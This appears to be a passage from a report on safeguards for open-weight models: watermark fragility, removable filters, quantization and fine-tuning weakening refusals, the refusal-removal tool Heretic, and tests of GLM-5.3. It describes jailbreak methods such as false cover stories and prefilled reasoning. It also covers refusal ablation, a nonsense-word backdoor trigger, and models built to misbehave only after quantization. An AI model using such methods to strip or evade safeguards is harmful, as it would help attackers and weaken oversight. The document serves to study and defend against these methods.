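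The 48-bit mark was also fragile. One user found that compressing an image as a JPEG, which most websites do, could reduce the share of bits that a detector read correctly from 85% to 56%. Guessing would get 50%. The same user found that SDXL images made on their own machine with Diffusers, Hugging Face's library, usually matched all 48 bits, while those from Hugging Face's hosted service matched about 21. That is no better than chance, so the hosted images almost certainly had no watermark.

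InvokeAI offers a watermark but leaves it off by default, since it makes files somewhat larger and some users report that it lowers image quality. The developers encourage people to turn it on before sharing images online because, like ari-holtzman, they want to protect future training data. Few users seem likely to do so, since they would get a larger file and perhaps a few specks in the image while the benefit goes to others.

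| Layer | Watermark's default | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's original code | On | Anyone who edited the code |
| Diffusers, Stable Diffusion 1 | Absent when ari-holtzman asked | Nobody needed to |
| Diffusers, SDXL | On if a separate library is installed | Any developer, with one setting |
| InvokeAI | Off | The user, who first has to turn it on |

Stability AI's *Stable Safety* says the company labels AI-assisted images from its own hosted services under an industry standard for recording where content came from. People who download its models don't get those labels automatically. A developer who wants downloaded models to mark their images can put the watermark in the weights. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues do this by fine-tuning the decoder, the part of the generator that produces the final pixels, so that every image contains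 a hidden signature. Diffusers, InvokeAI and any other program running the model would then produce marked images without any work by their maintainers. Someone could still deliberately replace or retrain the decoder to produce unmarked images.

### Watermarks on text

Text watermarks depend even more on the runtime. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, and the runtime picks one. A typical watermark uses a secret key to favour some tokens over others, and a detector with the key can recognise the pattern in a long enough passage. The runtime's code applies the watermark, so a model's developer can't include it just by publishing the weights.

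Transformers supports several watermarking methods, including SynthID Text from Google DeepMind, but the developer has to turn one on and choose a key. If someone converts the same model to GGUF and runs it in another program, its output has no watermark unless that program has its own watermarking code and the user sets it up with a key.

Maintainers have little reason to make text watermarks a default. If everyone used the same public key, anyone could work out how to remove or forge the mark, but if each user had a private key, nobody else could check the text. Text watermarks work much better in a hosted service than in a program on a laptop, because a company that serves one model from its own computers can keep the key secret and run a detector.

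### Whether removable filters are worthless

Kamachee and colleagues call external filters "empirically weak safeguards" because users can trivially disable them. This criticism holds for people who set out to make abusive images. A filter they can remove with one setting will hardly slow them down, and the history of Stable Diffusion 1 supports this.

But the same paper makes a good case for imperfect barriers. Kamachee and colleagues cite research on online piracy, where removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined people could still find the copies. They also note that many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers, who may give up more easily. If a little extra effort deters people, a filter that is on by default should deter some deepfake makers, especially in an application with no setting to turn it off.

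A filter also protects people who don't want explicit images. InvokeAI's developers note that Stable Diffusion 1.5 occasionally produces them by accident. These users have no reason to disable the filter, so its accuracy matters far more to them than how easy it is to remove.

Meng and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much a default checker could reduce sexual images. With their prompts, the checker cut the rate from 23% to 8%. If half of all users turned it off and both halves used the same prompts, the overall rate would be 15.5%, about a third lower than with no checker. People who turn it off are more likely to want explicit images, so the true reduction would be smaller. Nobody seems to have measured how many users turn it off, and knowing that would settle most of this argument.

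Because SDXL doesn't include a safety checker by default, the developers in the forum threads who wanted one had to ask how to add it, and they were prepared to do the work. Stable Diffusion 1 came with a checker already enabled.

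## What quantization tools test, and what happens to refusals

Refusal training is harder to lose than a filter or a default prompt because it is in the weights, but quantization changes almost every weight. Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that the chat models people run on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies of the model the developer tested. The people who make these copies usually check that the copies are still capable, but only assume that they still refuse the same requests.

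### Rounding weights to four bits

A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so a quantizer can't store a weight such as −0.33 directly. It divides the weights into small blocks, stores one scale for each block, and stores each weight as a whole number. In llama.cpp's Q4_0 format a block has 32 weights, and the runtime recovers each weight with a formula that Unsloth's *Dynamic 3.0 GGUFs* gives as

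weight = whole number × block scale

Suppose that the largest weight in a block is 0.70 and that the whole numbers run from −8 to 7. A scale of 0.10 then lets 7 stand for 0.70. The quantizer divides every weight by 0.10 and rounds the result. (llama.cpp sets the scale slightly differently, but the principle is the same.)

| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
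|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.03 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

The block needs 128 bits for its 32 whole numbers and 16 for the scale, or 4.5 bits per weight instead of the original 16. If the block also contained a weight of 7.0, the scale would have to be 1.0, and the last three weights in the table would become zero. Small blocks limit this damage to a few weights at a time.

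Other methods try to reduce the damage from rounding. GPTQ and AWQ use sample text, called calibration data, to choose stored values that change the model's output less. llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format uses about 5 bits per weight, and users can supply an "importance matrix", a file computed from calibration data that the quantizer uses to identify the weights that matter most. The bitsandbytes library offers NF4, a 4-bit format whose 16 values are unevenly spaced.

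### Who makes the copies

The maintainers of llama.cpp write the quantizer, but anyone can run it with a single command and upload the quantized model. Some developers quantize their own models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Google did with Gemma 3. Companies such as Unsloth, which also makes fine-tuning software, specialise in quantizing other developers' models. Unsloth counted more than 5.1 million downloads of its Qwen3.8 copies in five days.

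Individual uploaders also make copies, and they share materials with the companies. Unsloth tested an earlier version of its method on calibration texts that two GitHub users, bartowski1182 and tristandruyen, had posted. A popular copy can therefore depend on the work of a model developer, a tool's maintainers, a company and a hobbyist, with no agreement among them about who checks its refusals.

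### Perplexity, KL divergence and other tests

The oldest common test is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a piece of text. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gave the *i*-th token probability *p*ᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A tester runs the original and the quantized copy on the same text, and a small increase in perplexity suggests rounding did little damage.

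KL divergence compares the two models directly. At each point in the text, the original gives every possible next token *v* a probability *P*(*v*), and the copy gives it *Q*(*v*). The divergence at that point is

KL = Σ *P*(*v*) ln(*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*))

It is zero if the two models agree exactly. Testers usually report the average over thousands of tokens, in units called nats.

| Tool or tester | Test |
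|---|---|
| llama.cpp's quantizer | Perplexity, KL divergence or both |
| Qwen's guide to making GGUF copies | Perplexity |
| LLM Compressor, used with vLLM | Accuracy on 250 school maths problems |
| Unsloth | KL divergence, agreement with the original's next tokens, and MMLU, a general-knowledge exam |
| localbench, an independent tester | KL divergence over about 250,000 tokens |

None of the tests in this table counts refusals. The documentation for llama.cpp's quantizer, *quantize*, lists perplexity and KL divergence as the usual measures of what a quantized copy has lost. vLLM's guide to LLM Compressor gives a ready-made command for the maths test. localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark* describes test text that includes coding, general chat, tool use and science. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and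 Koto, 2026) says that research on the quantization methods AWQ and GPTQ has also focused on perplexity and accuracy in standard benchmarks.

Some of these testers know that their tests are limited. In llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, the maintainers warn that fine-tuning typically makes a model's perplexity worse even when people prefer its answers. This is a problem because perplexity is the main test of chat models, which are all fine-tuned. Qwen's guide says in a footnote that the usual Wikipedia text isn't a good test for such models, but calls it "very common and easily accessible". Unsloth rejects perplexity altogether, because a quantized copy can do worse on some tokens and better on others and still get the same score. With KL divergence, these differences can't cancel out.

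### How an average can hide a lost refusal

KL divergence can still miss a change in refusals. Suppose a model has received a harmful request and has only two possible first tokens, "Sorry" with probability 0.55 and "Sure" with probability 0.45. After quantization, the two probabilities have swapped. The divergence at this token is

0.55 × ln(0.55/0.45) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ 0.02 nats

With greedy decoding, in which the runtime always picks the most likely token, the original refuses and the copy complies. Yet 0.02 nats is small even at the token where the decision happens. If a test of 250,000 tokens contained 100 such decisions, they would add about 0.000008 nats to the per-token average. Kaya's ordinary 4-bit copies made harmless text less likely by 0.038 to 0.144 nats per token, thousands of times as much. A test that uses only Wikipedia articles wouldn't contain any of these decisions.

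Real models are vulnerable to this because refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. Kaya made a version of Llama 3.2 3B with half the usual rounding error. The probability it gave to harmless text changed by only 0.005 nats per token, probably too little for a perplexity check to detect, but it complied with jailbreak prompts 5.8 percentage points less often than the original. The same check would presumably also miss a change that made the model comply more often.

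Runtimes can also quantize the cache that holds the conversation while a model answers. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, reports that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals this way while its perplexity rose by only 3%. An operator could therefore weaken refusals by changing a runtime setting, even with an exact copy of the weights.

### Experiments on quantized refusals

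A developer can deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after quantization, including in GGUF format. Quantizing a model that nobody has altered this way is more common, but its effect on refusals is less clear. Research up to 2024 gave mixed results, and larger experiments since then have found effects ranging from no change to the loss of most refusals.

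In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues had five linguists judge answers to 1,067 questions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, in *Q-resafe* (2025). *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) has the largest comparison of formats, with 51 combinations of model and format across six models. For *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (2026), Prasad and Pal collected about 322,000 answers from nine models. Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

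| Experiment | Model | Quantized copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 4-bit QUIK | Safe answers 90.6% before, 90.8% after |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 2-bit QuIP# | Safe answers 90.6% before, 78.8% after |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 4-bit AWQ | Attack success 25.1% before, 42.4% after |
| Kadadekar | Llama 3.2 1B | 4-bit GPTQ | Refusals down 68 points |
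| Kadadekar | All six models | Q4_K_M | Refusals changed by less than 3 points, as judged by another model |
| Prasad and Pal | Seven of nine models | 4-bit AWQ | Attack success the same or lower |
| Prasad and Pal | SmolLM3-3B | 4-bit AWQ | Attack success 18.5% before, 36.0% after |
| Kaya | Llama 3.2 3B | 4-bit, default settings | Compliance with jailbreaks 45.0% before, 34.8% after |
| Kaya | Qwen3-4B | 4-bit, default settings | No significant change |

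The clearest pattern is that quantizing to fewer than four bits is risky. When Chen and colleagues quantized Llama 2 7B with AWQ, attacks succeeded 10.5% of the time at 8 bits, 17.4% at 4, 29.5% at 3 and 38.6% at 2. The 2-bit copy that Kharinaev and colleagues tested was also worse in general, producing gibberish or repeating itself in 6.3% of answers, compared with 0.7% for the original.

At four bits, neither the quantization method nor the model alone predicts the effect on safety. Kadadekar found nine quantized copies whose answers kept their quality while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points, and seven of them used AWQ or GPTQ. But Prasad and Pal also used AWQ and found little harm in most models. In automated tests by Kharinaev and colleagues, the QUIK method left Llama's safety almost unchanged but lowered Mistral's by about 8 points. AWQ affected Llama more, lowering its safety by 3.6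 points compared with 1.7 for Mistral. A maintainer who tested a method on one of these models and declared it safe could therefore be wrong about the other.

Some of the worst results probably have more to do with training than with rounding. Chen and colleagues also tested QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantized model. The original Llama 2 answered 0.3% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on harmless conversations, the 8-bit model answered 41.7% and the 4-bit model 42.3%. If rounding were the main cause, the 4-bit model should have done much worse than the 8-bit one. Their AWQ result in the table is a fairer test of rounding because it compares the original and the quantized copy under the same sampling settings, which the researchers chose to provoke harmful answers.

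### Why two 4-bit copies can behave differently

Kaya's experiment best explains these disagreements. Two of the three models changed, in opposite directions. Llama 3.2 3B refused more jailbreak prompts, but it also refused more harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a harmful answer when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens. The increase was 6.2 points, from 18.0% to 24.2%, according to an automated judge, and 19.4 points according to Kaya's own labels, though the second estimate has a wide margin of error.

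To find the cause, Kaya measured the error that rounding had added to each weight. Kaya then tested some models with these errors shuffled within each block and others with random noise of the same size instead. Across six such models for each original, the average change in behaviour was close to zero (+0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama). When Kaya reversed the sign of the real errors, the estimated changes in behaviour reversed too, although neither result was statistically significant by itself. When Kaya scaled the real errors up or down, the changes grew or shrank roughly in proportion.

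The change in refusals therefore seems to depend on which weights round up and which round down. A different 4-bit method produces different rounding errors, so it may change refusals differently or not at all. If this holds for larger models, which Kaya didn't test, users can learn very little about one 4-bit copy of a model from a good result for another.

The evidence is most reassuring for Q4_K_M. Neither Kadadekar nor Kaya found a substantial change in refusals with it, although Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies after wider safety checks. The result may not apply to Unsloth's copies, which, unlike Kaya's, use an importance matrix and a different format for each layer. An 8-bit copy is a simpler option for users with enough memory, since none of Kaya's showed a significant change after correction for multiple tests.

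Even with those 8-bit copies, the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of the prompts, about equally often in each direction. This is a reason to distrust single examples. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) prints a request that a model refused at 16 bits and answered at 4 bits in the NF4 format. This shows that such a switch can happen, but anyone who tried enough prompts would probably find one with almost any copy.

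Most of these experiments used short requests in English. Al Hakim and colleagues also tested Korean and Arabic and found that safety deteriorated more in those languages. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, reports that quantized copies of several models, including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, still refused harmful requests but produced stereotypes, without being prompted to, in about a quarter of open-ended answers. The rate stayed between 24% and 27% across the levels of compression, so the originals may well have had much the same problem. Ferrara's results are therefore better evidence that refusal tests miss other kinds of harm than that quantization causes them.

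### Repairing a quantized model

Q-resafe, Chen and colleagues' method, uses the original model to retrain the quantized copy. Both models answer the same prompts, and the training treats the original's answer as better than the copy's. It adjusts only the weights that a scoring formula marks as important for safety. On a 4-bit Llama 2, the repair reduced the attack success rate to 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for the original, and took 1.2 hours on a graphics processor.

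The researchers say the repair changes only the most essential weights, but their standard setting updates the top 60%. Updating 20% left attack success at 13.9%. The repair is still cheap for a company like Unsloth, though less so for a hobbyist, and it adds another round of training to a simple conversion.

Another approach is to leave the important weights at 16 bits and quantize the rest. Al Hakim and colleagues score each weight by how strongly it affects the model's performance on safety and fairness data, subtract a multiple of its effect on ordinary text, and keep the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits. Chen and colleagues tried a similar approach with AWQ, and attack success returned almost exactly to the original model's level under most sampling settings. Both methods avoid retraining but make the file larger. Since the damage varies so much between copies, an uploader should probably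 test first and repair only the copies that need it, or try another format.

### Whether fidelity is enough

Unsloth says, "Our goal is to match the original model." This is a sensible scope for someone who makes quantized copies, because the model's developer has already decided what the model should refuse. A perfect copy would keep those decisions, and no one downstream would have to make a moral judgment. It would also keep the original's faults, but users could reasonably blame the developer for those.

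By that standard, though, a copy has to match the original's refusals too. Unsloth or llama.cpp's maintainers could test this by giving both models the same requests and counting the differences, without deciding which requests a model ought to refuse. The result would be just as useful to people who dislike refusals, because a copy like Kaya's Llama, which turned down more harmless requests, is also unfaithful.

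Unsloth already has most of what it would need to test whether quantization changes refusals. Its Divergence-300 test gives the original and quantized models 300 prompts and checks whether the first 32 tokens of their responses match, which is about where a refusal would appear. The prompts come mostly from coding and maths benchmarks, along with long documents and text in non-Latin scripts. Unsloth could add a few hundred harmful requests and some harmless ones that sound dangerous.

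The tester would have to label each answer as a refusal or not, because matching exact wording is too strict a test. In one of Kaya's settings, only 7% to 35% of the replies from 8-bit copies matched the original's word for word, yet the rate of harmful answers hardly changed. The tester would also have to count changes in both directions. Given 400 jailbreak prompts, Kaya's 4-bit Llama refused 54 that the original had answered and answered 13 that the original had refused. Counting only the 13 would have made the copy look less safe than the original.

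A company has little reason to object to the time an audit takes, since Xu and colleagues offer one for quantized deployments that takes 35 minutes. The objection is stronger for a volunteer who uploads ten sizes of every new model, and llama.cpp's maintainers could help most here by shipping a refusal comparison alongside the perplexity tool. Choosing the prompts would involve some judgment, but maintainers and uploaders already make such choices. Unsloth, for example, refined its calibration data for coding, chat and multilingual use, so its copies are more faithful in those areas by design.

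In practice, Unsloth also does more than reproduce models faithfully. The company advertises its "active role in fixing bugs in major models", and it has corrected chat templates that made models call tools wrongly. These fixes are probably welcome, but a template also contains the labels that give the system prompt priority over the user's messages. Anyone who changes a template should therefore check that the model still follows safety instructions, in addition to checking that it calls tools correctly.

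### What users see on a copy's page

Users rarely seem to press uploaders about refusals. On Hugging Face, ten discussion titles for a popular GGUF copy of Qwen3.8-27B mention speed, a chat template, a wrong file type, an "incorrect quantization" and a 2-bit version that performed worse than before, but none mentions refusals or safety. People who want a more permissive model have no reason to complain if they get one, and most other users never see how the original model would have answered.

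They may also assume that the developer's safety tests cover the copy. The re-uploads of Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 kept the developer's documentation, but two uploads can't show what most uploaders do. Unlike an exact duplicate, a quantized copy has different weights from the ones described by the safety scores on the developer's card. Leaving out the card would avoid that mismatch, but users would lose the developer's warnings. Ferrara recommends that every evaluation record the precision of the model tested. Uploaders could similarly keep the original card and add a note identifying which results came from the original model and which, if any, came from the copy.

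## Fine-tuning libraries and tools that remove refusals

People fine-tune a model to change its behaviour, whereas people who quantize one want its behaviour to stay the same. A company might fine-tune a general chat model to answer customers in the company's style, for example. Fine-tuning can also change which requests the model refuses, even when the training data has nothing to do with refusals.

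### Why harmless training data weakens refusals

Fine-tuning gives the model example conversations and adjusts its weights to make the example answers more likely. If *θ* stands for the original weights and Δ*θ* for the change to them, the usual method looks for the change that minimises

−Σ ln *p*(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ; *θ* + Δ*θ*)

Here *s*ᵢ is the system prompt in the *i*-th example, *u*ᵢ is the user's message, and *p* is the probability that the model gives the desired answer *a*ᵢ. The formula rewards refusals only if some of the examples contain them, and a company's customer-service records probably won't. If the model stops refusing harmful requests during fine-tuning, the formula doesn't penalise it.

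Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how much this matters. They fine-tuned two chat models on public datasets of ordinary instructions, with one pass through each. The models were Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers. The researchers then gave the models 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst score.

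| Model | Harmless dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

Ordinary data weakened the models' refusals but didn't erase them, and most requests still got something better than the worst answer. The researchers suggest that a model may forget its safety training as it learns new material, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse, but they didn't establish which explanation is right. In GPT-3.5, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected, so a developer who tested only a few questions about bombs could miss most of the damage.

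Qi and colleagues used Meta's recommended training settings for Llama 2, but they also found that the damage was generally greater when they changed the weights in larger steps or used fewer examples per step. The maintainers of a fine-tuning library therefore influence refusals when they choose default settings, even if they are considering only speed and quality.

Removing refusals takes very little data. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 gave the most harmful kind of answer to 80% of test requests. GPT-3.5 did so for 88.8% after training on ten examples, and the training cost less than 20 cents.

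These models are old, and Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment with harmless fine-tuning also used Llama 2. Their figure of about 42% is higher than Qi and colleagues' 16.1%, but the two teams used different training methods and scored answers differently. Neither figure is a good guide to how harmless fine-tuning would affect a model released in 2026. The more recent evidence, on the model GLM-5.3, concerns people who remove refusals deliberately.

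### What fine-tuning libraries leave to the user

Most people who fine-tune a model use a library. Popular ones include Hugging Face's TRL and PEFT, Axolotl, Unsloth and LLaMA Factory. According to its README, LLaMA Factory lets users "easily fine-tune 100+ large language models" without writing code. In March 2025 Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, recorded 43,283 GitHub stars for the project, which users give to projects they like or want to follow.

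A standard fine-tuning run produces new weights and a record of the loss, the quantity in the formula above. The loss falls as the model gets better at the training examples, whether or not it still refuses harmful requests. A standard run doesn't test the model on such requests, so unless the developer adds a test, a run that damaged the model's refusals looks the same as a successful one.

The licences don't require a test either. LLaMA Factory, TRL, PEFT and Axolotl all use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use the software for any purpose. A model's own licence could be stricter. Qi and colleagues suggest that one could require safety checks before anyone releases a fine-tuned version, though they admit that this would be difficult to enforce. The developer of GLM-5.3 chose the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and that licence has no such condition.

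The maintainers of these libraries can argue that their tools are neutral, and they have a better case than the developers of face-swapping software. Ecosyste.ms lists reinforcement learning from human feedback among LLaMA Factory's topics, and this is one of the main methods developers use to teach refusals. The same library can strengthen or remove a model's refusals, depending on the data.

But this argument doesn't help a developer who weakens refusals by accident. If a company fine-tunes a model as a tutor for schoolchildren, its maintainers and customers almost certainly want the refusals to survive.

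Qi and colleagues proposed that open-source training tools mix safety data, meaning harmful requests paired with refusals, into every run by default. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the Alpaca dataset, adding 500 safety examples cut the share of answers rated most harmful from 31.8% to 19.7%, which reversed a little under half of the increase caused by fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 examples cut it only to 22.1%.

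Adding safety data to a user's data by default would be awkward, because the library would produce a different model from the one the user asked for. It might also cause more false refusals, and Qi and colleagues didn't examine in detail how much the safety data reduced the model's usefulness. Maintainers could more easily justify offering it as an option.

A refusal test seems a better default because it doesn't change the model. As with quantized copies, the library could compare the model's refusals before and after fine-tuning. A guard model such as Llama Guard could score the answers on the user's machine. The developers Gao and colleagues interviewed lacked concrete guidance about safety, and showing them the two refusal rates at the end of a run would provide some. Users who wanted to remove the refusals could ignore the results.

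A dishonest developer could cheat on the test. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to answer harmful requests only when three nonsense words followed them. It gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary harmful requests, but to 63.3% of those with the extra words. This is a good reason not to trust a stranger's test results, but it doesn't matter to a company checking its own model.

Scanning the training data would be less useful than testing the model. When the researchers gave three moderation tools 100 harmful instructions, OpenAI's flagged 17 and the other two flagged 4 and 6. Even a perfect scanner would have passed the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, because harmful data wasn't the problem with them.

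### Heretic and the case for removing refusals

Some developers regard refusals as a fault and build tools to remove them. The best known is Heretic, which, according to its Hugging Face page, is meant to remove "censorship (aka 'safety alignment')" from language models. The project's members also publish models they have altered with it. People usually call such models "abliterated" or "uncensored".

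The NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026) found that Heretic can remove a model's refusals in as little as a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this work once required a senior data scientist, but a person with a $400 laptop can now do it.

People who remove refusals from a model also measure how often it still refuses. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an altered copy of GLM-5.3 whose uploader reported that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The uploader measured refusals because the purpose of the work was to remove them.

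Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine". He compared AI to a search engine when speaking to NPR, and said criminals use it because it is a tool. He objects to a "very small set of entities", the big AI companies, deciding what is acceptable. He also worries that only the powerful will have unrestricted models, which would "lock in power structures forever".

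Parts of this case are strong. Models do refuse harmless requests, as Meta discovered with Llama 2's default prompt. Even people who worry about these models see uses for them. Schwartz mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at NCITE, a counterterrorism research group funded by the US government, says the police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Weidmann is also right that a few companies control access. OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before they can use the models best at exploiting security flaws.

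The comparison with a search engine is less convincing, because a capable model can write a new attack for a particular target, while a search engine finds pages that somebody has already written. "Answering machine" is also a poor description of some altered models, which Hunter found encourage the user, praising a plan to build a bomb as a great idea. He fears the effect on someone with no other social contact. These models probably behave this way because a developer trained them to be friendly and someone else removed their ability to refuse.

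George Kurtz complains that these models give advanced abilities to anyone, "regardless of intent, with no guardrails". He runs CrowdStrike, which sells protection against hackers, so he has an interest in people taking the threat seriously. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, makes a more careful argument. He accepts that determined criminals could remove the refusals themselves, but thinks offering everyone ready-made copies is very different, so his complaint is mainly about what hubs allow.

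Heretic is so easy to use on a small model that downloading somebody else's altered copy saves little work, but for a model the size of GLM-5.3, a ready-made copy can save thousands of dollars in computing.

There is little evidence about what people do with these models, because they run on users' own machines, where developers can't see the conversations. NPR cites a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an "uncensored" model about explosives, and a cybercrime forum where someone recommended Heretic to a person planning scam calls. These cases show that people with bad intentions are interested in such models, but neither shows that an altered model made an attack possible.

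Andrew Arditi helped establish the science behind tools like Heretic. In a 2024 paper, he and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. This research made refusals easier to remove, but it also gave developers a good reason not to rely on them. Arditi doesn't fully side with Weidmann or the critics, and told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn".

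### Counting refusal-removed models

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) is the largest study of these models. It identified 8,608 Hugging Face repositories by searching names, tags and model cards for words such as "uncensored" and "abliterated". It tested 20 altered models on requests involving topics such as election disinformation, crime and evading regulations. They complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. Size made little difference, and some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as ones with 70 billion.

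More than half of the models were in GGUF format, so their uploaders probably expected people to run them at home. The top 5% of uploaders accounted for over 60% of downloads. A fairly small number of people therefore decide which altered models most users get.

By contrast, companies that run models for customers seldom offer altered ones. On OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to hosted models, only one of 529 models was uncensored. These companies have reputations to protect, as do Replicate and the owner of the image demo who kept the safety checker on.

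The figure of 8,608 is a rough count. The search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", so some of the models may still refuse normally, while altered models with ordinary names would not appear. The study also left out image generators. Its download figures don't measure the number of users, since someone who starts a new cloud machine may download the same model again, and they are incomplete because some repositories hide their downloads.

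NPR found more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic in July. Both totals are lower than the one from 2025 because the searches were narrower. The tenfold rise since 2024 is more meaningful, though some of it may reflect a change in the method or label that people prefer. A total of 6,500 would be about 0.2% of the public models on the hub.

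### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model with 320 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. Z.ai trained it to find security flaws by having it practise hacking tasks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company announced the model on 14 August but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls.

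Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is in the weights, so anyone who runs the model on their own servers has to add their own screening and monitoring.

In September, Anthropic published its own tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) concluded that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". According to the summary in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack on a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, succeeded 56 times, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

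The researchers also tested whether the model would agree to attack a critical system in a simulated setting. They made 50 attempts with each of three methods.

| Method | GLM-5.3 complied | Whether a customer can try it on Anthropic's hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a false cover story | 64% | Yes, but Claude refused |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it | 92% | No |
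| Removing the refusals from the weights | 100% | No |

The 12% is how often the model succeeded at a difficult task, and the 100% is how often it agreed to try a harmful one. A model without refusals will still fail at most of the attacks it attempts.

The 100% also comes from a test of only 50 requests, and a model that refused 6% of the time could still comply with all of them by luck. In a separate test, the altered model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, compared with more than 90% before the change. It did no worse on science questions afterwards.

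Anthropic spent only about $4,400 on computing for this and estimated that an experienced team would need about $1,200. Other people put modified versions online within days of the release, and Hugging Face later removed one of them. But the model is far too large for a laptop, so users have to own or rent data-centre hardware.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Vonk points out that Anthropic's report doesn't mention Z.ai's two-week delay. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has less of a commercial interest, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but placed it about four months behind the best American models. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on the same browser test, compared with 100% for the best American model. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is much higher than Anthropic's 12% because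 CAISI gave partial credit and counted the best of three attempts.

Government testers had reached similar conclusions about the previous version, GLM-5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as the best models released four months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described the model's results on safeguards and security as "mixed". So Z.ai had some warning, about five weeks before announcing GLM-5.3, that its safeguards needed work.

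So far, there is no public sign of the damage Anthropic fears. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence, but the weights had been public for little more than a month, and victims often can't tell which tools an attacker used. Fasano and colleagues also accept that the model can help defenders. One of them used it to find several unknown flaws in a popular browser, which Anthropic then reported to the browser's maintainers.

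### Leaving hazardous material out of training

A developer who expects others to remove the refusals can try to build a model that contains less information about causing harm. NPR cites early research suggesting that models give out less information that is dangerous if developers filter material about biological weapons out of the training data. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss.

Moonshot AI removed hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Constantin reports cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Like refusal training, this safeguard is part of the weights, but a tool like Heretic doesn't undo it. Stokel-Walker found someone advertising an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may answer every request, but removing the model's refusals doesn't teach it the material left out of its training.

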